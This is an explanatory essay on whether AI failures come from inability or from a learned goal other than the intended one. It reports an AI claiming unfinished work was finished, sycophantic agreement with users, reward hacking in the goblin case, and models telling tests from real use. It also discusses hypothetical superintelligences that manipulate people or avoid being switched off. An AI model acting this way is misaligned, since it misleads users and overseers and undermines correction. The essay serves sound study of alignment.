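# Capability and motivation as explanations of why AI systems miss their designers' goals

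## Failing from inability and failing from a different goal

AI systems often do things their designers did not want, either because they lack the ability to do better or because training has directed their behaviour at a different goal. Ozy Brennan's *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* illustrates the difference with a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret its camera image. Or it may have been trained on data in which every soldier wore a hat and no civilian did. The developers wanted a drone that shoots only soldiers, but one that shoots only people in hats would have scored just as well on those data. A drone that learned to target hats would shoot a child wearing one, even if it could aim and see well.

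### Intended, specified and learned goals

The word "goal" has three meanings in that story. The *intended goal* is what the designers or users want from the system, including things they would never think to say, such as not shooting children. The *specified goal* is what they wrote down or built in: an instruction, an objective, a scoring rule or, for the drone, a set of labelled examples. The *learned goal* is what the trained system's behaviour is actually directed at, in this case hats. Misalignment is a mismatch between the learned goal and the intended one, not a lack of ability.

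Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind made nearly the same distinctions in 2018, in the first post of a blog that Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. According to Analytics India Magazine, they called the three parts the ideal specification (the "wishes"), the design specification (the "blueprint") and the revealed specification (the "behaviour").

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. Specification gaming occurs when the specification rewards something the designers did not want. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data and leads to different behavior from the intended goal only in new situations. The drone is a case of goal misgeneralization, because its training data contained no instruction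 to shoot civilians in hats but did not rule it out.

The learned goal comes from training, not directly from a developer. For a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and have it predict what comes next. Whenever the prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about the world and about what people tend to want, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The *International AI Safety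 Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives human preferences and verifiable correctness in mathematics or code as the two prominent sources of such scores. Reinforcement learning favours whatever inside the model led to high scores, and more than one learned goal can lead to the same scores.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a mild real case. OpenAI wanted a playful style for ChatGPT users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward it had built for that style scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The models were clearly able to write without mentioning goblins, but they learned to mention them. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output and contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet during training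 mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that setting. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own outputs as later training examples helped spread the habit. By the time it found the cause, it had already begun training the next model, GPT-5.5, and it had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool.

### What a failure may lack

Brennan sorts failures into incapable and misaligned, which is slightly too coarse because "incapable" covers two separate problems. A system may lack *understanding* of the goal, meaning that it cannot say or predict what people wanted and distinguish that from what they did not want. Or it may understand the goal but lack the *skill* to achieve it. A system with both understanding and skill may still lack the *motivation* to pursue the goal.

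"Motivation" here means whatever determines what a system does, out of all the things it can do. The word implies nothing about feelings or consciousness, and Brennan gives the same warning about "goals". A motivation can be a single plan or aim, but it can also be a goblin habit or a loose set of rules of thumb that happened to score well in training.

| Understanding | Skill | Motivation | Example |
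|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | A coding assistant builds an app to teach small children to read, and puts written instructions in it |
| Yes | No | Yes | A chatbot miscounts the letters in "strawberry" |
| Yes | Yes | No | A chatbot praises a weak argument because the user said they liked it |
| Yes | No | No | An AI agent skips the hardest parts of a long job and reports the job finished |
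| No | Yes | No | A loan-screening program marks applicants down for belonging to a minority group |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An assistant jokes about death to a user who has not mentioned being at a funeral |

Most of these interpretations are open to dispute, but miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is one of the clearer cases. Language models receive text in chunks, not letters, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives "str", "aw" and "berry" as a possible division of the word. A model that miscounts the letters is therefore more like a person with poor eyesight than one who has misunderstood the question.

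The case for calling flattery a lack of motivation rests on comparing a model's responses to users with different opinions. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user asked a model to comment on an argument and said whether they liked or disliked it. The model's verdict agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. The model could evidently both praise and criticize, and the user's stated opinion strongly influenced which it did.

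The cause of the skipped work is less clear. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left large, loosely specified tasks incomplete and then claimed to have finished them. When asked directly whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not, so it had some grasp of what the user had asked for. But it tended to skip the parts it was more likely to get wrong, which suggests that weak skill also played a role. Redwood Research acknowledges that in many of its examples, it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability.

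In the funeral joke example, also from Shah and colleagues, the assistant was missing a fact about its surroundings, which is not one of the three lacks. Shah and colleagues class the result as a mistake, not misalignment.

Brennan's drone is harder to classify than any of these. If the drone's only concept of a soldier is "person in a hat", it lacks both understanding and the right motivation. If it can tell soldiers from civilians and fires at people in hats anyway, it lacks only the right motivation. The child dies in both cases, and the story is compatible with either. Much of the disagreement over whether missing the point is a form of stupidity depends on which of these two drones people have in mind.

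### Why the diagnosis matters

More capability tends to fix the first two problems. A model that has learned more about children is more likely to realise that they can't yet read the instructions, and a better vision system will help a drone that can't aim. But more capability can make a wrong learned goal more harmful. Suppose the hat-seeking drone fires at ten civilians in hats. It shoots five of them if it hits half its targets, and nine if an upgrade raises its accuracy to 90%.

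*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates the distinction with a system that has two learned parts. One predicts the outcomes of possible actions, and the other estimates how much reward each outcome would bring. The system chooses the actions whose predicted outcomes get the highest estimates. Improving the first part should make the system less clumsy in unfamiliar surroundings, but if the second part is systematically biased, better prediction only makes the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The paper also describes a toy experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was always useful. In the test keys were plentiful, and the agent kept collecting them, quite skilfully, long after it had more than it could use.

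The paper behind that experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), suggests that failures of this kind might be more dangerous than plain incompetence, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent mostly flounders. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out, however, that in real settings a wrong goal often comes with visible failure, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose goals are badly wrong. This is some reassurance about gross errors, but less about a system whose learned goal matches the intended one in every situation anyone has thought to check. The drone's learned goal, for example, matched the intended one until the drone encountered a child in a hat.

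The remedies differ too. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend better capabilities, ordinary safety engineering and staged deployment. For misalignment, they recommend improved oversight during training, backed by monitoring and access controls like those a security team would use for an untrusted insider.

A wrong diagnosis also leads people to misjudge what a system can do. Hallucination, or confidently stating invented facts, is one example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists writing without false statements, at very high reliability, among the things that most experts agree current systems cannot do. Brennan classifies hallucination as misalignment because training rewards correct guesses but not an honest "I don't know", so models learn to guess. Brennan adds that the internal patterns associated with lying are active when models hallucinate, but the argument doesn't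 depend on this stronger claim. To the extent that models have a usable signal of their own uncertainty and leave it out of their answers, anyone who attributes hallucination purely to inability underestimates them.

Such underestimates matter most in safety testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A poor test result would then be weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

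### From failure to misunderstanding

An AI system's failure to do what we wanted does not show that it misunderstood us, though people often infer that it does. The inference first assumes that the system was unable to do what we wanted, but the flattering chatbot was able to answer candidly and did not. It then assumes that the inability came from a lack of understanding, but a model can understand a request to count the letters in "strawberry" and still be unable to count them correctly.

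Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what shows on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with two students, one who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Performance is therefore unreliable evidence of competence, whether the result is a success or a failure. The hat drone, for example, performed flawlessly on its training data, but this did not show that it had learned what a soldier is.

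There is still some reason to infer inability from failure. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) defends a version of this inference. It argues that language models' systematic errors with language count against understanding because they have no straightforward explanation of the kind available for people's slips. The models it tested are now old, but the form of the argument doesn't depend on them. It is an inference to the best explanation, a form that even critics of the conclusion accept. *Deflating Deflationism* allows someone to keep crediting a system with an ability after a failure only if a plausible alternative explains the failure better than the lack of that ability does.

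The dispute is therefore about what else could explain the failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, the division of text into chunks, context length and limits on output. It gives the example of a false-belief test, which asks what a misinformed person will think or do. A base model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign higher probability to the right continuation. A learned goal other than the intended one is another possible explanation. It can produce the same wrong answers as ignorance, and it may persist however the question is reworded.

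### Whether every bug is misalignment

A commenter on Brennan's post objected that the word "misalignment" had become too broad. If any departure from ideal behaviour counts, so does ordinary buggy code. The commenter thought alignment had been worth studying because it named a new kind of risk, an actively hostile machine, and said that most of Brennan's examples did not involve such hostility.

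The commenter has a reasonable point about breadth. The essay *What is the alignment problem?* defines an aligned system as one that does the intended task as well as it could, and its everyday examples of misalignment include a computer that restarts without saving your file. In *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Alexander (2018) remarked that the gap between the ideal and the revealed specification is not unique to machine learning, or even to software.

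The point about hostility is correct but incomplete. Redwood Research doesn't interpret the unfinished work it describes as sabotage or as the pursuit of a coherent hidden goal. But the hat-seeking drone isn't hostile either, and few people would want it flying above them. It differs from a program with a typing error because its skills are intact but serve the wrong goal. A payroll program that divides by the wrong number has no working method for computing the right wage. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) draws the same distinction, counting a case as a capability failure if the model was not capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

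That answers the commenter only if there is a usable test of what a system was capable of. *What is the alignment problem?* concedes that it is generally very hard to prove that a system could do something when it doesn't do it. The essay compares the problem to calling customer service. When the representative doesn't answer a question, the caller can't tell whether the representative doesn't know the answer or has orders from the company not to give it.

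## The view that missing the intended goal shows a lack of intelligence

When an AI system misses its designers' goal, it can be hard to tell whether it misunderstood the goal or was pursuing a different one. Some writers think this doubt cannot arise about a very powerful AI. They argue that a machine able to defeat every attempt to stop it would have to be extremely clever, and that an extremely clever machine would know what its designers meant. Disaster stories in which a brilliant machine follows an instruction to an absurd literal conclusion therefore seem to require the machine to be both a genius and an idiot. This objection is called the "dumb superintelligence" charge, where a superintelligence is a machine that far outdoes people at almost every mental task.

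### The nanny and the smiley faces

Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) sets out this view in detail. The nanny in the title comes from a *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus, who imagined that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, had published a similar story about a superintelligence that rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously suggested this. He finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it suggests the same thing.

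The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early version of this argument in 2006. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had described an AI that learns from pictures to recognise smiling human faces and, once it is powerful enough, fills the galaxy with tiny smileys. Hibbard objected that this AI is supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that even a million training pictures might not teach the AI to exclude smileys if none of them showed one. He thought that critics like Hibbard were imagining a ghost in the machine, a separate agent that reads the code and decides whether to obey it.

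Loosemore's paper says that no ghost is necessary, because the programmers could add "checking code" that compares what the machine plans to do with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but he worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire their brains without first asking permission. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer 2015 version of the paper, adds that Yudkowsky assumes, without saying so, a machine that ranks efficiency above everything else, when its designers could easily rank it lower.

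Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to have different checks in mind. Yudkowsky's is a quantity to maximise, and a machine could indeed score very high on it by rewiring its programmers. Loosemore's requires people to agree to any plan before it goes ahead, including a plan to rewire them. That is harder to cheat, so Loosemore has the stronger argument here, provided that someone builds such a check and the machine has the right idea of what counts as agreeing.

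### Knowing that you can be wrong

Loosemore believes that all these stories share an assumption, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that obeys the doctrine cannot consider that its reasoning has gone wrong, even when it meets strong evidence that its conclusion is unsound. But he argues that any intelligent machine would know that many of its concepts have vague boundaries, that new information overturns old beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to stop a search early and use what it has found. If it also obeyed the doctrine, it would act as if it were infallible while knowing that it wasn't.

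He imagines the nanny's programmers reminding it that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a design error which makes it act against their intentions would be a perfect example. They then tell it that the drip is such an error. The disaster follows only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care. He thinks MIRI's writers accept this picture, because two of them had compared superintelligence to a genie that recognises only precise rules and so violates common sense.

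The 2015 essay extends the argument to the machine's past. If the nanny ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip, Loosemore writes, it probably "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", and a machine like that would never have learned enough to become superintelligent. He also predicts that a machine with this flaw would find it and propose a redesign long before anyone gave it access to dopamine, because the contradiction would make its reasoning unstable.

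Loosemore's complaint is about consistency and does not require the machine to share human values, so he rejects the reply that he is treating machines as if they were people. He also objects to formal definitions of intelligence that would count the nanny as intelligent simply because it optimises well. He thinks a definition should start from the intelligence that people already have.

The redesign he has in mind replaces one kind of machine with another. One, which he calls *canonical logical AI*, stores its knowledge in symbols that each stand for something identifiable, and combines them by rules of logic. A separate component contains statements of its goals and a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The machine then picks the actions with the highest expected number. If the utility function is wrong, no other part of the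 machine is designed to overrule it.

Loosemore's alternative is *swarm relaxation*, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many of the weak constraints between them as they can. For example, a reader might see "the c_t chased the mouse" with the middle letter smudged. The smudge might look slightly more like a "u", but "chased" and "mouse" both suggest an "a", so the reader sees "cat" without working through a proof. Any single clue can be overruled. Loosemore wanted a machine's motives to work the same way, so that a plan would have to fit with a large body of knowledge about happiness, consent, medicine and what people complain about. He counted about seven billion people as working swarm relaxation systems, and no logical machines with anything like general intelligence.

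### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A machine powerful enough to force the drip on everyone would understand what people meant when they asked it to make them happy.
2. It would notice that the drip conflicts with what they meant.
3. A system that notices such a conflict corrects its goal, or at least drops the plan.
4. A system that noticed the conflict and carried on would make errors of the same kind everywhere, and so could never have become that powerful.

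Therefore no machine powerful enough to force the drip on everyone would do it.

Premise 1 is plausible. People would resist the drip, and to overcome their resistance a machine would need to predict their actions, which is hard without a good idea of what they want. The psychologist Steven Pinker supported the premise in 2018 by counting the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence. On that account, a machine that can't work out what "make us happy" means is less intelligent than the one described in the story.

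The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related argument in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). In one of her examples, the owner of a Roomba vacuum cleaner wanted it to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba started driving backwards. Mitchell argues that machines need humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them values. For instance, we want an AI system to be truthful, but we may also want it to protect someone's privacy or avoid insulting someone, and nobody can list all such exceptions in advance. If doing what people mean requires this much understanding of context, it probably requires something close to general intelligence. Mitchell complains that most discussions of the danger nevertheless imagine a machine that surpasses people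 in all cognitive tasks but lacks common sense.

In 2022 she called grasping humanlike concepts the most important open problem in AI. Language models have since become much better at inferring what people mean from context, which makes premise 1 easier to accept. But the premise applies only to machines that nobody can stop. The hat-seeking drone can kill a child without understanding anybody, so the argument is no reason to worry less about it or the many other systems that are just capable enough to do damage.

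### Which part of the machine notices

Premise 2 requires some part of the machine to notice the conflict. In the exchange under the 2015 essay, Loosemore gave the example of a gardening robot whose goal is to pick strawberries and which somehow concludes that it must use a flamethrower. The robot knows all about strawberries. It can predict that only smears of charcoal will reach the kitchen, and it can hear the people there protesting. He thinks this much evidence makes the conflict easy to find.

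One commenter replied that the source code would somehow have to compare the goal statement with the machine's knowledge of the world. A machine can know a great deal about people and never make that comparison. The commenter suggested that if it found that its job was to maximise a function labelled "programmers satisfied", it might well take the label at face value and treat the question of what satisfies its programmers as already answered.

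Loosemore is right if the robot's goal is to bring the cook strawberries that are fit to eat. Using the flamethrower then fails by the robot's own standard, and better reasoning will lead the robot to reject it. But if the goal is merely to get the strawberries off the plants and into the kitchen, charred strawberries may count as a success. The robot can then accept that the cook objects without contradicting anything it believes.

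The nanny case depends on the same question. If the nanny's learned goal is happiness as people ordinarily understand it, the drip is a mistake, and a more intelligent nanny would avoid it. If its learned goal is a high level of some pleasure signal in the brain, the drip achieves it. This second nanny could explain that people meant something else, and it would have made no mistake in its reasoning. Premise 2 can be true of both nannies, since both can notice that the drip isn't what people meant, but only the first nanny's goal gives it a reason to do anything about it.

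### Why noticing would change the goal

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. A commenter on the essay imagined programmers who want benevolence, which the commenter labelled B002, but write down a different rule, B001. They build a superintelligent machine to maximise B001, and it discovers the difference. The commenter asked why it would then rewrite itself to maximise B002. Another commenter argued more generally that a machine that revises its goal for a reason must be judging that goal by some further goal. Either that further goal stays fixed, or changing it requires yet another reason.

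The second commenter also thought that Loosemore had confused infallibility about facts with infallibility about goals. A machine can be very uncertain about facts, including mathematical ones, and still be quite certain of its goal. Such a machine would revise its plans given evidence that the drip won't raise pleasure or that people will sabotage the pumps, but not given evidence that its designers never intended pleasure to be the goal, because that has no bearing on how to raise pleasure. Similarly, people who know they have a poor sense of direction have a reason to check the map, but no reason to change their destination.

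A third exchange showed that "infallibility" can refer to two different kinds of machine. The first does something stupid because it believes its conclusion is correct. The second realises that the plan is stupid but carries it out because its design compels it to. Loosemore said he had meant something very close to the second. But that machine doesn't think it is infallible, so there is no longer a contradiction between "I can be wrong" and "I can't be wrong". It knows what people intended and isn't moved by it, which is how many of his opponents describe the danger.

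The first of his two answers was that critics who say the machine will side with B001 are just repeating the story his paper set out to refute. That is a fair complaint about a particular comment, but it still doesn't explain why the machine would switch.

Loosemore's second answer is better. The disaster stories are supposed to be about engineers who did their best to make a friendly machine and failed anyway, so it doesn't help to object that the engineers might leave out an obvious safeguard. When a commenter asked about an AI without empathy, Loosemore compared its makers to people who design a bridge without trying to use materials that could hold a person's weight. By the same reasoning, only a badly designed system would lack a part that compares its plans with people's wishes and stops the system when they conflict, for example by putting it into a safe mode.

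If we accept this, premise 3 becomes true of well-designed machines, but it is no longer a claim about intelligence. The nanny abandons the drip because someone gave it a good check that can veto plans, and a nanny without that check may be just as clever. The original charge was that the story contradicts itself, whereas the defence is that competent engineers would prevent it. That may well be right, but we would need to know how hard the engineering is.

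Loosemore sketches how the machine would work. It first checks whether a plan gives people a choice or forces something on them. If the plan involves force, the machine asks a sample of people about it, and at the first hint of objections it asks everyone. It never forces the plan on anyone who objects, and "we don't understand this" is a sufficient objection. The commenter he was answering thought that this might work, but only if the machine's idea of "forcing" matches ours in strange cases as well as ordinary ones, and if the machine explains its plans in terms that people understand. The commenter also warned that if the machine searches for plans that people will approve of once they have heard the explanation, it will tend to find plans with very persuasive explanations.

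### Whether a wrong goal would have shown up earlier

Premise 4 is strong when applied to a machine whose reasoning is broken in general. In the comments, Loosemore imagines a machine that sets out to answer a move in a game of postal chess and instead takes the baby to the compost heap. As he says, a machine that regularly did this sort of thing couldn't impose its will on anything.

But a wrong goal needn't have such effects. One commenter observed that if only the top-level goal is wrong and the rest of the system is highly optimised for achieving it, the machine won't make mistakes along the way. In Ngo and colleagues' two-part system, prediction can go on improving while the reward estimates stay wrong. The nanny might also have looked quite normal early in its development. Before it has drips or any power over people, the best ways for it to raise pleasure may be to tell jokes and recommend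 good restaurants, as a nanny with the intended goal would. Yudkowsky made the same point about his smiley machine, which appears to work fine during development.

The predicted redesign has a similar weakness. Loosemore expects the machine to look for the "best" way to remove its instability, and a commenter asked what "best" means here. A machine with a fixed top-level goal would presumably judge new designs by how well they serve that goal. It might well keep the old goal and adopt more flexible reasoning, since that is useful for nearly everything, and so become a better judge of how to get people onto the drip.

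### Goals made from the same concepts as knowledge

In a swarm relaxation machine, the whole machine does the comparing that critics asked about. Loosemore describes it as an AI whose internal work has come to consist entirely of sanity checks. Its knowledge of people's wishes directly affects its plans, so discovering that everybody hates the drip would count against the drip even without a higher goal requiring this. Some of his defenders in the comments argued that the burden of proof lies with the critics, because a designer has to isolate the goal from this knowledge to get the nanny, and that extra feature needs explaining.

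Mitchell reaches a similar position from psychology in her column for Quanta Magazine. She disputes the *orthogonality thesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. She thinks nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could insert a goal. Human goals are bound up with a person's intelligence, sense of self and surroundings, and she expects that a generally intelligent machine would likewise have to develop its goals. She disagrees here with Pinker, who holds that being intelligent and wanting something are separate matters. His view leaves the gap at premise 3 open, because a machine could then interpret a request perfectly and want something else, whereas her view would narrow the gap if machines resemble us in this respect.

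But people are weak evidence for premise 3. Mitchell herself mentions that people often act against their values. People are also the seven billion working examples of swarm relaxation, so a mind that works this way can evidently notice such a conflict and carry on anyway.

A web of weak constraints is reliable only if the constraints don't all fail together. Loosemore relies on them being largely independent, which the commenter who pressed him doubted. Suppose a plan is judged by the majority of eleven constraints, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If all eleven constraints come from the same skewed experience and fail together, the majority is wrong 1 time in 10, no better than a single rule. The drone's data were skewed like this, since every soldier in them wore a hat. Loosemore concedes that nobody can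 prove mathematically that such a system will behave correctly, but he trusts it because systems of this type work so well in practice.

Loosemore was at least right that the logical machine was a poor guide to what engineers would build. Language models are neural networks, which spread their knowledge over huge numbers of connections, and nobody writes a utility function into them. But developers then shape them with reinforcement learning, which he dismissed in the comments as a disaster. The rule that produces the scores can be wrong however much the network knows, as OpenAI's goblin reward was. And when Claude Opus 4.5 left work unfinished and admitted it when asked, the same network contained both the knowledge of what the user wanted and the tendency to do less. Having the goal and the knowledge in one network is evidently not enough, because the concept of what the user wanted also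 has to steer the network's behaviour.

The argument is strong for a system that does work like that. If its goal is whatever people mean by "happy", and it represents that goal with the same concepts it uses to understand them, then learning more about people will also bring what it pursues closer to what they mean, and a plan like the drip would be a sign of stupidity. The nanny and the smiley machine are different because each is imagined with a goal fixed in advance and a planner that serves it without question. Anyone who uses these stories as evidence about AI in general has to show that other designs, including the ones developers actually train, can end up with the same separation between what a system understands and what it pursues.

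## The view that a system can know what was intended and not pursue it

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, answered an early version of Loosemore's objection in an essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In its opening, someone summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled and ends up sitting in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that this can't have happened, because a genie too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it would not be a superintelligence. The wisher also reasons that a genie would hate them only if someone had deliberately built it that way, which nobody had done.

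Bensinger argues that a machine could understand perfectly well what people meant and not try to bring it about. He says this possibility is left out when the same reasoning is used to argue that safe AI is easy because developers only have to tell the machine to be friendly. According to that argument, a machine that can't understand the instruction is too dumb to hurt anyone, and one that can understand it should be simple to design to obey. The machine Bensinger describes would respond to a wish in whatever way served its own goal, without needing any malice.

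### Why the finished machine can't help with the first version

Bensinger thinks developers can't rely on telling a superintelligence to become friendly once it learns what "friendly" means, because they have to give the instruction before the superintelligence exists. In his picture, developers write a much simpler program, the seed, which improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. The instruction has to go into the seed, at a time when neither the seed nor its programmers can define friendliness. So the programmers write down some signs that they think go with friendliness, and the seed uses those as its guide.

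Suppose one of the signs is that people thank the machine. The seed may grow into a superintelligence that is extremely good at getting thanks. By then it could explain exactly what its programmers should have written instead, but it would have no reason to make the correction, because it would then get fewer thanks. The programmers needed that explanation before they started, but no superintelligence existed then to provide it.

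Bensinger also considers a shortcut in which programmers build a machine that follows the real meaning of whatever people say, then ask it to satisfy their preferences. But the programmers would have to write code that specifies what it is for a sentence to mean something, and he suspects that this may be ten thousand separate problems. A speaker's meaning also depends on unstated goals, so the shortcut may still require them to describe human values.

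### The Outcome Pump

Bensinger presented his essay as a follow-up to Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which is about how much a stated goal can leave out. Yudkowsky's central example is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, and the user can adjust how likely a reset is after each outcome. If the pump resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times out of 100.

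The user in the story is in a wheelchair, and their mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user shows it a photograph of her and sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky, quickly taking her away from the centre. The pump also has a regret button, which makes a reset almost certain if the user presses it, but a burning beam flattens the user before they can reach the button.

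The user could rule out explosions, but then the mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. The user would also prefer her unburned and not terrified, and would sacrifice the family dog, but not another person, to save her. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

The story doesn't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion for weaker devices. A pump that could only summon fire engines would be fairly safe with a short wish, and he makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. His conclusion is much more plausible for a device that can search through almost every physically possible future.

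The Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" can't misunderstand its user, because it doesn't understand anything. Adding a mind that could describe the user's hopes in detail wouldn't help if the pump still ranked futures by how far the user's mother was from the burning building. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim that a superintelligence would find human values very hard to understand or predict. He said it is about the complexity of what we need to get an AI to *want*.

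### An AI that knows what its programmers meant

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes the same difficulty for a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it, ultimately in mathematical operations and the contents of memory. A poor definition can lead to what Bostrom calls *perverse instantiation*, where the AI satisfies the stated goal in a destructive way that nobody foresaw. In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, people ask an AI to make them smile and it manipulates their facial muscles.

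Bostrom then supposes that the programmers have somehow given the AI the goal of making us happy. The AI puts electrodes in our brains, or copies our minds into a computer and plays one minute of bliss on a loop. He imagines a reader protesting that a superintelligence must know we didn't mean this, and he agrees that it may. But the AI is pursuing our happiness and not its programmers' intentions, so what they had in mind matters to it only where knowing this helps it reach its own goal. Knowing what they would object to could, for instance, help it avoid being switched off.

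Like the nanny's drip, the bliss loop succeeds only if the AI's goal is narrower than what people ordinarily mean by happiness. Bostrom's example therefore illustrates indifference to what people meant, but it also assumes that the programmers failed to capture what they meant.

### Belief, desire and the orthogonality thesis

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining won't make you pick up an umbrella unless you also want to stay dry. If he was right, a machine could believe everything true about human wishes and still need a desire before it did anything about them.

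Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, draws on Hume to support the orthogonality thesis, which Mitchell disputes. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is useful whether the end is curing diseases or counting the grains of sand on a beach. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes the thesis as related to Hume's but narrower, because it avoids loaded terms like "ethics".

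The word "almost" allows for some odd exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom doesn't think the orthogonality thesis depends on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Even if some beliefs can, an agent could have stronger desires that override them, or could become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Someone might also build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

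He also separates intelligence from full rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning around it, for example by arranging all his dental work for Tuesdays.

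Bostrom's definition of intelligence makes the thesis easier to defend, partly because it leaves out any ability to recognise which ends are worth having. Leaving this out is reasonable when we want to predict what a powerful system will do, but someone who thinks intelligence includes that ability won't find the thesis very persuasive.

### Whether understanding a value means being moved by it

Some philosophers think that moral beliefs are an exception to Hume's rule. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines *motivational internalism* as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least minimal motivation. On this view, nobody could sincerely judge that stealing is wrong without having some motivation not to steal. Externalists deny that the link is necessary. If internalism is true, a machine that sincerely judged the nanny's dopamine drip to be wrong would have some motivation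 not to use it.

Intelligence and moral competence seem connected in people. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But these were humans who presumably had some sympathy for other people before they began to reason about ethics, so the observation is weak evidence about a machine that starts without any. Dung also argues that anyone who infers from internalism that a superintelligence must be moral misunderstands what internalism implies.

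Understanding what designers want doesn't require a moral judgement. The machine only needs to believe something like "they don't want me to use the drip", which is a belief about the designers. Similarly, a person who keeps no religious dietary laws can know what an observant friend won't eat and cook the friend a suitable dinner, but still eat bacon the next day. This person understands the rule but doesn't accept it as a reason to avoid bacon. People also use contraception despite knowing what sex is "for" in evolutionary terms. Internalism doesn't apply to any of these beliefs, because none of them is a moral judgement.

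Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three conditions that must hold for moral truth to stop a superintelligence from pursuing a harmful goal. An objectively true morality must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and knowing it must compel the agent to act accordingly. He calls these together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The third condition is stronger than internalism as *Meta-ethics and AI* defines it, because that definition requires only a minimal motivation, which could easily lose to a strong desire for paperclips.

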